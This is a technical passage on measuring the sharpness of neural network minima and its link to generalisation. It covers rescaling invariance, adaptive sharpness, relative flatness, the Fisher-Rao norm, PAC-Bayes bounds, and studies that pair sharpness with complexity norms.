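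Cohen and colleagues approximated training with infinitely small steps for a standard image network with batch normalisation, and the largest eigenvalue climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The same network also trains at a learning rate of η = 0.16, where the limit is 2/η = 12.5. The largest eigenvalues of networks trained at different learning rates may therefore mostly reflect those learning rates, and a correlation with test error may come from the effect of the learning rate on generalisation. This can be checked by multiplying each network's largest eigenvalue by its learning rate. If the products are all close to 2, the eigenvalue adds little information beyond the training settings. Cohen and colleagues claim no connection between this eigenvalue and generalisation.

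Shallow or wide networks and easy data sets may never reach the limit of 2/η, and with cross-entropy the largest eigenvalue often drops at the end of training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that training that converges ends slightly below 2/η. Below the limit, other settings also affect the eigenvalue. Yoo and colleagues found that curvature rises more with larger training sets and deeper networks. More training data normally improves generalisation, so when training sets differ in size, the largest eigenvalue can wrongly suggest that the network trained on more data generalises worse.

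Most practical training uses small random batches, and then the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the full training loss does not settle at a predictable value. Cohen and colleagues found it lower for smaller batches. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) argues that batch sharpness settles near 2/η instead. Batch sharpness is the curvature of the loss on one batch along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) tested this with 2/η = 200. At a batch size of 100, batch sharpness was about 183 and the full-batch eigenvalue was about 200, only 4% below the 208 reached with full-batch descent. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains why the full-batch value can mislead. Each step follows the loss of its own batch, so stability depends on the curvature of many different batches. The largest eigenvalue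 after ordinary training therefore probably reflects batch size as well as learning rate.

### Cost and cheaper substitutes

The table counts passes over whatever set of training examples you use for the measurement. A backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass.

| Measure | Setting | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 20 power iterations | 20 | 40 |
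| Trace | 100 random sign vectors | 1 | 101 |
| Average-case sharpness | 15 noise draws | 16 | 0 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 20 ascent steps | 21 | 20 |
| One-step worst case | 1 ascent step | 2 | 1 |

The trace needs only one forward pass because all the sign vectors can share one gradient calculation per batch, provided that the intermediate results stay in memory. Power iteration has to repeat the gradient calculation at every step because each vector depends on the previous product over all batches. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a 20-step worst-case search takes about as much computation as two training passes over the full 50,000 images, which is modest for one network but becomes heavy for a collection of a thousand.

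For large language models, even a few dozen Hessian-vector products take too much compute. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) proposes a substitute called critical sharpness, which is two divided by the learning rate at which the next weight update would stop lowering the loss and start raising it. Finding that rate takes fewer than ten forward passes. Critical sharpness rises and then levels off during training, as the largest Hessian eigenvalue does, but the two values can differ because critical sharpness measures curvature along the update rather than along the direction of greatest curvature.

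Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, compute the gradient on the same batch at two successive sets of weights from the training run, then divide the length of the difference between the gradients by the distance between the weights. This takes one extra gradient computation per step, and they report that the result closely approximates the largest eigenvalue. The method requires access to the training run, so it can't be used on a finished network that someone else trained.

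For networks that output probabilities, Liu and Gurevych use the trace of the Fisher information, which is the average squared length of the gradient of log p(ŷ|x). Here p(ŷ|x) is the probability the network gives label ŷ for input x. With cross-entropy loss, this trace equals the trace of the main part of the Hessian, and it needs only first derivatives. The label ŷ must be drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. Using the true label instead is an easy mistake, and it changes the result greatly for well-trained networks. In the two-class case, an example with p = 0.99 for its correct class should contribute in proportion to p(1 − p) = 0.0099, but with the true label it contributes in proportion to (1 − p)² = 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller.

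## Correcting sharpness for the scale of the weights

All the sharpness measures described so far depend on the sizes of the individual weights, and in many networks one can change those sizes without changing any output. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that one can therefore turn almost any trained network of a common type into an equivalent one whose minimum is as sharp as one likes. The two networks generalise equally well despite the difference in sharpness.

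### The rescaling argument

In a network built from ReLU units, each unit applies the function ReLU(z), which is z for positive z and zero otherwise. This means that ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α. Therefore, if we multiply all the weights leading into a unit by α and divide all the weights leading out of it by α, the two factors cancel.

The smallest case is a network with two weights and the output w₂·ReLU(w₁·x). With one training example, x = y = 1, and a positive w₁, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. At such a pair, the Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁² and off-diagonal entries of 1. One eigenvalue is zero because the loss does not change along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, so the other equals the trace, w₁² + w₂².

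| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Hessian trace | Worst-case sharpness, ρ = 0.1 | Trace after multiplying the Hessian on both sides by the absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.011 | 2 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.022 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.50 | 2 |

At (10, 0.1), reducing the second weight by 0.1 sets it to zero and changes the output from 1 to 0. At (1, 1), the same reduction changes the output by only 0.1. The last column shows the main correction, described below.

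Dinh and colleagues prove in general that shrinking one layer and enlarging the next can push both the top eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian above any limit, because multiplying a weight by α divides the second derivative of the loss with respect to it by α². In a network with several layers, this rescaling can push all but n of the nonzero eigenvalues above any limit at once, where n is the number of weights in the smallest layer. It can also raise worst-case sharpness by shrinking a layer until its norm is ρ. The ball of allowed perturbations then includes a network in which that layer is zero, which gives the same output for every input.

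In the example, rescaling can raise the trace without limit but cannot lower it below 2. Some networks have no such lower bound. Weight normalisation, for example, stores each weight vector as a length and a direction, and the length of the vector that stores the direction doesn't affect the outputs. Enlarging that vector makes the minimum flatter with respect to it, without any change to other layers.

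### What the argument proves and what it leaves open

Different sets of weights can give a network the same outputs, and so the same test error, but different raw sharpness. Raw sharpness therefore cannot determine generalisation. If one network generalises better than another and is also flatter, rescaling its weights can make it the sharper of the two without changing its outputs. Dinh and colleagues still accept that, among the minima that training found, those that generalised well tended to be flatter, and they ask for a definition of flatness that takes the parametrisation into account.

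Ordinary training may never reach the rescaled weights. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, because the two squares always change at the same rate. Training from (0.5, 0.3) ends near (1.04, 0.96), where the trace is 2.006. To end at (10, 0.1), the squares would have to differ by 99.99 at the start. Gradient descent with learning rate η also cannot settle where the top eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, so it cannot end at (10, 0.1) if η is above 0.02. Weight decay also pulls the weights towards (1, 1), the minimum with the smallest sum of squares.

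Networks from similar training runs may therefore have weights on similar scales, so raw sharpness may rank them sensibly. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that the total norm of the weights, which rescaling also changes, can still help to explain generalisation gaps among networks trained on small batches with weight decay. But the case for raw sharpness is weaker when the training settings change the scale of the weights, as different strengths of weight decay do.

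### Adaptive sharpness

Adaptive sharpness measures each disturbance relative to the size of the weight it disturbs. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the largest rise in loss over all disturbances δ for which the vector of ratios δᵢ/|wᵢ| has length at most ρ. In the two-weight example, relative changes of u and v change the output to w₁(1 + u)·w₂(1 + v), which equals (1 + u)(1 + v) at every minimum because w₁w₂ = 1 there. The adaptive worst-case sharpness at ρ = 0.1 is therefore 0.011 for all three rows of the table. The scale of the weights cancels in the same way in any network, for any rescaling that leaves the outputs unchanged.

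At a minimum and for small radii, the Hessian formulas for plain sharpness also hold for adaptive sharpness, once one multiplies the Hessian's entry in row i and column j by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. Computing adaptive sharpness takes no extra passes over the data:

1. For average-case sharpness, multiply each noise value by the size of its weight.
2. For worst-case sharpness, write δ as |w|·u, with a separate u for each weight, and run the gradient ascent on u.
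3. For the trace or top eigenvalue, multiply the vector v by |w|, compute the Hessian-vector product, and multiply the result by |w| again.

Kwon and colleagues compared plain and adaptive sharpness on networks that differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout. The "ball" columns show results with a limit on the total length of the change to the weights, and the "box" columns show results with a limit on the change to each weight. The average is the granulated score, and all other entries are Kendall's tau against the generalisation gap.

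| | Plain, ball | Adaptive, ball | Plain, box | Adaptive, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All networks together | 0.174 | 0.636 | 0.257 | 0.616 |
| Batch size only | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.777 | 0.817 |
| Learning rate only | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.797 | 0.806 |
| Weight decay only | −0.297 | 0.534 | −0.469 | 0.656 |
| Dropout only | 0.102 | −0.092 | 0.161 | 0.225 |
| Average of the four | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.316 | 0.626 |

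Almost all of the improvement comes from ranking networks that differ in weight decay. Stronger decay leaves smaller weights, so a disturbance of fixed length is larger in proportion to them, and plain sharpness tends to put these networks in the wrong order. The correction hardly matters for differences in batch size and learning rate. Among networks with the same weight decay, the gain is therefore likely to be much smaller than the overall tau suggests.

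One drawback of the correction is that it does not disturb weights of exactly zero and barely disturbs very small ones. For stability, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant (0.01 in training) to each |wᵢ|, but this breaks the exact invariance. With that constant, the adjusted trace is 2.04 at (1, 1), 2.21 at (10, 0.1) and 5.00 at (100, 0.01).

Biases, the constants that units add to their weighted inputs, complicate the correction. Rescaling a unit multiplies its bias too, which suggests scaling the bias disturbance as for the weights. But biases can also be shifted without changing the network's outputs, for instance by raising the bias of a unit that is active on every input and lowering the biases in the next layer to match. Kwon and colleagues show that a sharpness measure unaffected by such shifts must use a bias disturbance of fixed size, which gives up the scale correction for biases.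 In their training experiments, scaling the bias disturbance did not improve test accuracy.

Correcting for scale also changes what the radius ρ means, so a radius chosen for one version cannot be reused for the other. With the box, ρ = 0.1 lets every weight change by up to 10% of its size. For training, Kwon and colleagues chose radii of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, ten times the radii of 0.05 and 0.1 used for the plain version.

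Andriushchenko and colleagues checked which rescalings occur in modern image classifiers. In residual networks, one can multiply the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation by α and divide the next layer by α. In transformers, one can multiply the query matrix by α and divide the key matrix by α, because only their product determines how strongly each part of the input attends to the others. Adaptive sharpness is invariant to these changes because they all multiply individual weights. When two transformer layers are separated by GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the factors cancel only approximately.

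Adaptive sharpness is not invariant to output-preserving changes that mix weights together. Suppose an attention score is the product of a query vector q and a key vector k, both equal to (1, 0), and the loss is ½(q·k − 1)². Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the score at 1. The plain Hessian trace stays at 2, but the adjusted trace falls from 2 to 1, so correcting for scale has made the measure sensitive to a rotation that does not affect plain sharpness.

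### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from the features, the signals that enter one chosen layer. If the layer multiplies a feature vector φ by a weight matrix w, then changing the features to φ + Aφ has the same effect as changing the weights to w + wA. So if a minimum is flat when weight changes are measured relative to w, the network tolerates small changes to its features.

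Their measure, relative flatness, uses the rows of w, each of which holds the incoming weights of one unit. For every pair of units s and t, it multiplies the dot product of their rows by the trace of the Hessian block that pairs the weights of s with those of t. It then sums these products over all pairs, including each unit with itself. Despite the name, a larger value means a sharper minimum. In the two-weight example, relative flatness is w₂²·w₁² = 1 for either layer at every minimum.

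Relative flatness is invariant to rescaling whole layers, but rescaling a single incoming feature can change it. For example, with features (1, 1), weights (1, 1) and the loss ½(output − 2)², the squared length of the weights and the Hessian trace are both 2, so relative flatness is 4. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 gives the same output but a relative flatness of 1.01 × 101, about 102. To prevent this, one first divides each feature by its spread over the training examples and multiplies its outgoing weights by the same number. Petzka and colleagues call this number the variance, but the factor of 10 cancels only if it is the standard deviation.

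Relative flatness needs second derivatives for only one layer. With d units and m inputs, there are d²m of them, or 8,400 for a layer with 10 units and 84 inputs. For a wide layer, estimating relative flatness takes less computation. One fills a square matrix A with random signs, forms v = wA, computes vᵀHv from a Hessian-vector product, and averages over draws. The choice of layer matters, since Petzka and colleagues found a weaker correlation with the generalisation gap when they used a different fully connected layer.

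The theory also assumes that labels are locally constant, meaning that a small change in the features of a training example does not change its correct answer. Without this condition, a network that gives the same answer for nearby features can be wrong. Petzka and colleagues tested this assumption on artificial data in which they could move the classes closer together. As they did so, the correlation between relative flatness and the generalisation gap weakened, and it disappeared when labels were no longer locally constant. The assumption is reasonable for recognising objects in photographs but less reasonable for predicting a continuous quantity.

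### The Fisher-Rao norm

The Fisher-Rao norm of Liang, Poggio and colleagues (*Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, 2017) is computed from the weights and the gradient of the loss. For each example, one multiplies every weight by the derivative of the loss with respect to it, adds the products, and squares the sum. The norm is the square root of the average of these squares over all examples. Rescaling leaves it unchanged because multiplying a weight by α divides its derivative by α.

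For networks with ReLU-like units and no biases, the sum has a simple form. Enlarging every weight by 1% multiplies the output of a network with L hidden layers by 1.01 to the power L + 1, so the squared norm equals (L + 1)² times the average of (f·∂ℓ/∂f)², where f is the output and ℓ the loss on one example. (With several outputs, one adds the products f·∂ℓ/∂f before squaring.) Computing this takes a single forward pass. Because the formula depends on the weights only through the outputs, any two networks of equal depth that compute the same function have the same norm, even if their weights differ by a rotation. With biases the formula fails, but the norm is still invariant to rescaling.

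As with the trace of the Fisher information, the labels should be drawn from the network's own predicted distribution, because with the true labels the norm is zero at every minimum that fits the data exactly. In the two-weight example, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 around the prediction, the squared norm is 4 at every minimum. This equals wᵀHw, so the norm measures curvature only along w, the direction that enlarges all the weights together.

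Liang and colleagues found that the version with the network's own labels was 1.61 after training on CIFAR-10 and 2.12 after training on the same images with random labels, where no network can generalise. The version with the given labels rose from 22.68 to 35.98. Both versions are higher for random labels, as they should be, but separating real labels from random ones is much easier than ranking networks that all learned real patterns.

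### Normalising the outputs

Adaptive sharpness does not correct for scaling up the last layer alone. If the network already classifies every training example correctly, such scaling shrinks both the loss and the adaptive sharpness. Dividing the outputs by their standard deviation across the classes corrects for this. Andriushchenko and colleagues credit the method to Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, whose *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) proposed another measure of flatness that is invariant to rescaling.

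For example, outputs of (4, 1, 1), where the first class is correct, give a cross-entropy of 0.095, and doubling the outputs gives 0.005. After normalisation, the loss is 0.215 for both. The method does not work with two classes, because the two normalised outputs always differ by 2. The loss can then take only two values, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, so small disturbances usually do not change it.

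With more classes, the main drawback of normalisation is that training did not minimise the normalised loss, so that loss may have a slope at the trained weights. The doubling test for slope is therefore worth repeating after normalisation. Normalisation also discards the network's confidence, which affects the gap in loss but not the gap in error.

### Why invariance does not make a measure predictive

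A sharpness measure can be invariant to rescaling the weights and still fail to distinguish one network from another. A measure that gives every network the same value is a trivial example. Dinh and colleagues found a less trivial one when they defined flatness as the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays nearly constant. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, that volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, because the region extends along all the rescaled copies of the network.

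*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) cites a result by Kristiadi and colleagues that helps to explain this. Any sharpness measure becomes invariant if the definition of distance between weights changes along with the parametrisation. Invariance alone therefore does not determine which distance to use, and different distances rank networks differently.

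Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a model whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights. Under a simplifying assumption about the inputs, they obtain several adaptive measures, each a different norm of β. For example, one network could have β = (1, 0, 0, 0) and another β = (½, ½, ½, ½).

| Adaptive measure | Norm of β | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
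|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case, disturbance scaled to balance the two factors | sum of absolute values | 1 | 2 |
| Average-case, disturbance proportional to each weight | sum of squares | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-case, disturbance scaled to balance the two factors | largest absolute value | 1 | 0.5 |

All three measures are invariant to rescaling, but the first predicts that the network using a single input will generalise better, the last predicts this for the network using all four, and the second rates them equal. The first is right if only a few inputs matter, and the last is right if all of them matter about equally. The weights and the loss surface don't show which case applies. In 200 trained models of this kind, on a task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, even the right measure for the task reached a tau of only about 0.8 with test loss.

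Petzka and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 110 different minima and compared five measures with the generalisation gap. Relative flatness had the strongest correlation, but the Fisher-Rao norm, the only other measure of the five that is invariant to rescaling the weights, had the weakest. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that the flattest solutions generalise in some settings, and found flattest solutions that do not generalise in others. Correcting for scale removes one known source of error, but experiments still have to test whether the corrected measure predicts test error, especially in large modern networks.

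### A check to run on a trained network

Anyone can test whether a measure, or a particular implementation of it, is invariant to rescaling:

1. Choose a hidden layer of ReLU units with no normalisation between it and the next layer.
2. Multiply its incoming weights and its biases by 16, and divide its outgoing weights by 16. A power of two avoids rounding error.
3. Confirm that the outputs on a batch of training examples are unchanged.
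4. Recompute the measure with the same examples, radius, number of steps and random seed, and compare the two values.
5. Repeat with a different power of two for each unit, since a measure can pass the test for whole layers and fail it for single units.

Multiplying the incoming weights and biases by 16 and dividing the outgoing weights by 16 should change the plain Hessian trace by a predictable amount, which also tests the code. If the incoming weights and biases contributed 3 to the trace and the outgoing weights contributed 5, their new contributions should be 3/256 and 5 × 256, about 1,280 in total. An adaptive measure should keep the same value, up to its sampling error. If it does not, the usual causes are the stabilising constant, biases with disturbances of fixed size, or a gradient ascent whose steps ignore the size of the weights.

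In a network with batch normalisation, it is easiest to multiply the layer's scale and shift parameters by 16 and divide the weights after the next ReLU by 16. Multiplying the weights before the normalisation also works, but in evaluation mode one must also multiply the stored means by 16 and the stored variances by 256. In a transformer, the query and key matrices are the safest pair to rescale, because rescaling the weights on either side of a GELU would change the outputs slightly.

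Petzka and colleagues ran this check on a collection of 110 trained networks, rescaling the layers of each by random factors between 5 and 25 and recomputing every measure. Relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm did not change, but the correlations of the other three measures with the generalisation gap fell substantially. The scores of those three therefore depended on the weight scales that training happened to produce, so they may not carry over to networks trained with a different optimiser or weight decay. The three measures may still have been useful on the original networks, because training had not produced the rescaled weights.

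## Combining sharpness with a measure of complexity

Invariance to rescaling does not explain why a measure would predict test error. The usual theoretical explanation is a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on the test error that holds with high probability over the random choice of training examples (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). One term of this bound is average-case sharpness, and the other grows with the distance the weights moved in training, which is one measure of complexity.

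### Deriving the bound

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a network whose weights were fixed before seeing any data, with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network's true error exceeds its training error on n examples by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.5 percentage points.

A trained network breaks the assumption because its weights depend on the data. If training only picked one of M networks listed in advance, we could require the limit to hold for all M at once, which would replace ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) attributes the added ln M to having to learn which of the M networks is best. But weights vary continuously, so there is no finite list.

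PAC-Bayes bounds use two probability distributions over weights instead of a list. One fixes the first, P, before seeing the data, and may choose the second, Q, afterwards. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), or KL for short, is the average under Q of the logarithm of Q's density divided by P's, and it takes the place of ln M. If P gives equal probability to M networks and Q picks a single one, the KL is exactly ln M. The proof takes five steps, where Δ is a network's true error minus its training error:

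1. For any fixed network, the average of exp(2nΔ²) over random training sets is at most 2√n. This is a sharper relative of Hoeffding's inequality, due to Andreas Maurer.
2. Since P does not depend on the data, the same limit holds when one also averages over networks drawn from P.
3. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the training set is one for which the average of exp(2nΔ²) under P is at most 2√n/δ.
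4. For any quantity g, the average of g under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(g) under P. Setting g = 2nΔ² shows that 2n times the average of Δ² under Q is at most KL + ln(2√n/δ).
5. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound.

Expected test error ≤ expected training error + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

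Step 4 holds for every Q at once, which is why Q may depend on the data.

For a neural network, let Q be Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around the trained weights w, and let P be the same noise around the starting weights w₀. The log of the ratio of Q's density to P's at a point x is (‖x − w₀‖² − ‖x − w‖²)/(2σ²). Under Q, the first squared distance averages ‖w − w₀‖² + dσ² and the second averages dσ², where d is the number of weights, so KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²). The expected training error under Q equals the training error at w plus the average-case sharpness at noise σ.

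Suppose that n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and training moved the weights a distance of 50.

| Noise σ | KL | Term added to the expected training error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 125,000 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 13,889 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 1,250 | 0.11 |

An error can never exceed 1, so the bound at σ = 0.1 is useless. Larger noise shrinks the added term, but it also raises the training loss a lot unless the minimum is flat. Suppose the loss is smooth, lies between 0 and 1, and is zero at the trained weights. The noise then raises the loss on average by about ½σ² times the Hessian trace, and the added term is close to 50/(2σ√n). The table gives the σ that minimises the sum of these two terms for three values of the trace.

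| Hessian trace | Best σ | Average-case sharpness | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The best total is proportional to the cube root of the trace and to the two-thirds power of the distance. Making a network ten times sharper multiplies the total by 2.15, and doubling the distance multiplies it by 1.6.

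P must not depend on the training data, so w₀ can be zero or the random initial weights but not the result of an earlier run on the same examples. σ must not depend on the data either, although choosing the best of 1,000 values adds only ln 1,000, about 7, to a KL in the thousands. The bound applies to a network with random noise in its weights, and the trained network without noise may do better or worse.

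### Computing a bound that is below 1

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, were to their knowledge the first to obtain a useful generalisation bound for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained six networks, with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, to sort 55,000 images of handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. They then minimised the bound itself by adjusting the centre of the noise, a separate noise level for every weight, and the variance of P. They centred P on the random initial weights and accounted for the choice of variance by restricting it to a grid of values fixed in advance.

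The resulting bounds on the error were between 16.1% and 22.3%, while the noisy networks had a test error of 3.2% to 3.5%. The bounds were this low partly because they came from a tighter formula, which grows with KL/n instead of its square root when the training error is close to zero. For the network with the 16.1% bound, the square-root form derived above would give about 24%.

The KL was between 5,144 and 8,558 for the six networks trained on true labels and 201,131 for the one trained on random labels, whose bound was 1.35. The bound therefore separated networks that had learned something from one that had memorised. However, it put 10 of the 13 pairs of true-label networks with different test errors in the wrong order, using the test errors measured before noise was added. Those errors differ by at most half a percentage point, so this is a hard test, but a bound can be valid and below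 1 without helping to choose a network. Later work has looked for bounds that apply to the trained network as it is, which is the aim stated in the full title of *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

### Why sharpness needs a norm beside it

Sharpness is only one of the two terms in the bound, and shrinking σ can make it arbitrarily small while the other term grows. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) concluded that sharpness alone cannot limit a network's capacity. They centred P at zero, so the KL becomes the squared norm of the weights divided by 2σ².

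Their experiments supported the argument. They trained image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10, with either true or random labels, and measured worst-case sharpness. Random labels led to sharper minima in larger networks, as expected, but to minima that looked flatter in smaller ones. They then varied the noise level for each network and plotted average-case sharpness against the KL. The curves were clearly lower for true labels. At an average-case sharpness of 0.05, for instance, the networks with random labels had a larger norm.

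A harder test used the same 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of images with random labels. Every network fitted the correct images perfectly, yet test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness alone tracked test error poorly, while the norms and the combination of sharpness and KL divergence did better. In a third experiment, on networks of different widths trained on handwritten digits, test error kept falling as the hidden layer grew, but the combined measure improved only up to 128 units.

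Adding a norm does not solve the rescaling problem. In the earlier two-weight example, the squared norm of the weights equals the Hessian trace, so rescaling raises both from 2 to about 100. One response is to make the noise proportional to each weight, σᵢ = α|wᵢ|. Every weight then contributes 1/(2α²) to the KL, so for a given α the KL depends only on the number of weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* derives a bound from sharpness measured relative to the Fisher information matrix. That bound gets worse as the matrix's smallest eigenvalue shrinks, and in a ReLU network this eigenvalue is zero, because rescaling changes the weights but not the outputs.

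### Sixteen pairs of measures

Neyshabur and colleagues did not combine sharpness and complexity into one number, because the way the bound adds them is too loose to trust. Jiang and colleagues tested fixed formulas of this kind in their large 2019 study. The granulated score was 0.360 with average-case sharpness and 0.398 with worst-case sharpness, and leaving out the norm made little difference. Cheng and colleagues asked whether the problem was the idea of using two factors or only the formulas.

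They paired four sharpness measures with four complexity measures. The sharpness measures are the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and a finite-scale version of each, all in adaptive form. The finite-scale versions measure the rise in loss at σ = 0.5, which means random changes of typically half a weight's own size. The complexity measures are:

- The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights.
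- The path norm multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output, squares the products, sums them over all paths and takes the square root.
- The spectral norm product multiplies the largest singular values of all the weight matrices. Like the path norm, it is adjusted for depth by taking a root.
- The function norm ignores the weights. One runs the network on a fixed set of inputs, subtracts from each input's outputs their mean over the classes, and takes the square root of the sum of squares.

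For a single input with outputs (4, 1, 1), the centred outputs are (2, −1, −1) and the function norm is 2.45. Two networks that compute the same function always have the same function norm. Cheng and colleagues justify the norm as a stand-in for the KL between distributions over outputs. This KL cannot exceed the KL between distributions over weights, because it excludes differences in the weights that do not affect the outputs. Replacing it with a norm requires three simplifications: P is centred on zero, both distributions have equal noise in all directions, and Q is concentrated around the trained network.

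The networks in each collection shared an architecture, a data set and an optimiser but differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. Cheng and colleagues trained at least 48 networks per collection and kept the 24 to 58 whose training loss was at most 0.01. They scored each pair of measures in two ways. The first was a linear regression of the generalisation gap on both measures, which gives R², the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains, and the signs of the two coefficients, which should both be positive. They gave more weight to the second score, the Pareto contradiction rate, because a poor linear fit may only mean that the relation is curved.

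This rate, introduced earlier, counts only candidate pairs, in which one network is lower on both measures. It is the share of them that are contradictory, meaning that this network has the larger gap. Take four invented networks:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.3 |

B is flatter than C but more complex, so they are not a candidate pair. The other five pairs are candidates. A has the smallest gap, so its three pairs are in the right order. The pairs B and D, and C and D, are contradictory because B and C both have larger gaps than D. The contradiction rate is therefore two in five, or 40%.

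### What the pairs explained

The table gives contradiction rates in percent for the Hessian trace and its finite-scale version. The first three columns each cover a single collection of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on small random batches). The others pool four architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the same four trained with two optimisers, and six architectures trained across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ResNet18 and VGG13 are standard image classifiers, and "no BN" means without batch normalisation.

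| Sharpness + complexity | ResNet18 | ResNet18, no BN | VGG13, no BN | Four architectures | Two optimisers | Two data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace + function norm | 1.2 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 11.5 | 2.2 |
| Finite-scale trace + function norm | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Trace + parameter norm | 3.5 | 49.5 | 61.0 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 41.0 |
| Finite-scale trace + parameter norm | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 30.7 |
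| Trace + path norm | 15.1 | 61.0 | 66.7 | 70.1 | 49.4 | 51.9 |
| Finite-scale trace + path norm | 8.6 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 36.8 | 25.8 | 36.1 |
| Trace + spectral norm product | 54.0 | 80.6 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 47.5 | 53.3 |
| Finite-scale trace + spectral norm product | 14.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 28.2 | 19.6 | 32.7 |

The size of the disturbance matters most. With the parameter norm, replacing the trace with its finite-scale version cuts the rate from 61.0% to 3.0% for VGG13 without batch normalisation. Using the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace gives similar rates (59.0% and 5.6%). This fits the PAC-Bayes argument, in which a bound becomes useful only when the noise is far too large for the Hessian to describe the loss. One exception is vision transformers without layer normalisation, where the rate with the parameter norm rises from 24.5% to 39.5% at the larger scale.

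The function norm is the only complexity measure whose rates stay low when networks from different sources are pooled. The parameter norm works within a single collection, and on a wide residual network trained by SGD with weight decay it does as well as the function norm. It fails when architectures are mixed, probably because their weights have different typical sizes. For networks trained with AdamW, a common alternative to SGD that adapts the step size of each weight, even the function norm has to be paired with sharpness measured at the larger disturbance. Its rates on four AdamW collections are between 18.0% and 44.1% with the plain trace and between 3.6% and 6.7% with the finite-scale trace.

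The combinations clearly fail on the wide residual network without batch normalisation, where none has a rate below 27.7%. The finite-scale trace with the function norm has a rate of 31.3%, an R² of 0.32 and a negative coefficient for sharpness. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measures or a third factor would help.

### How much the contradiction rate leaves out

A low contradiction rate is misleading if few pairs are candidates, as in the earlier example of 30 pairs out of 100. Cheng and colleagues also report the share of all pairs that each measure alone puts in the wrong order, which is enough to calculate the share that are candidates. If two measures agree on a pair, they are both right or both wrong, and if they disagree, exactly one is wrong. The share of candidates is therefore (1 − a − b)/(1 − 2r), where a and b are the two measures' individual error shares and r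 is the contradiction rate. The fifth column below applies this formula to the finite-scale trace and the function norm.

| Networks | Finite-scale trace alone, wrong (%) | Function norm alone, wrong (%) | Contradiction rate (%) | Pairs that are candidates (%) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 13.3 | 25.7 | 1.5 | 63 | 0.95 |
| VGG13 | 21.2 | 24.1 | 2.8 | 58 | 0.97 |
| ResNet18, no BN | 19.1 | 16.2 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.85 |
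| VGG13, no BN | 17.5 | 13.1 | 3.4 | 74 | 0.85 |
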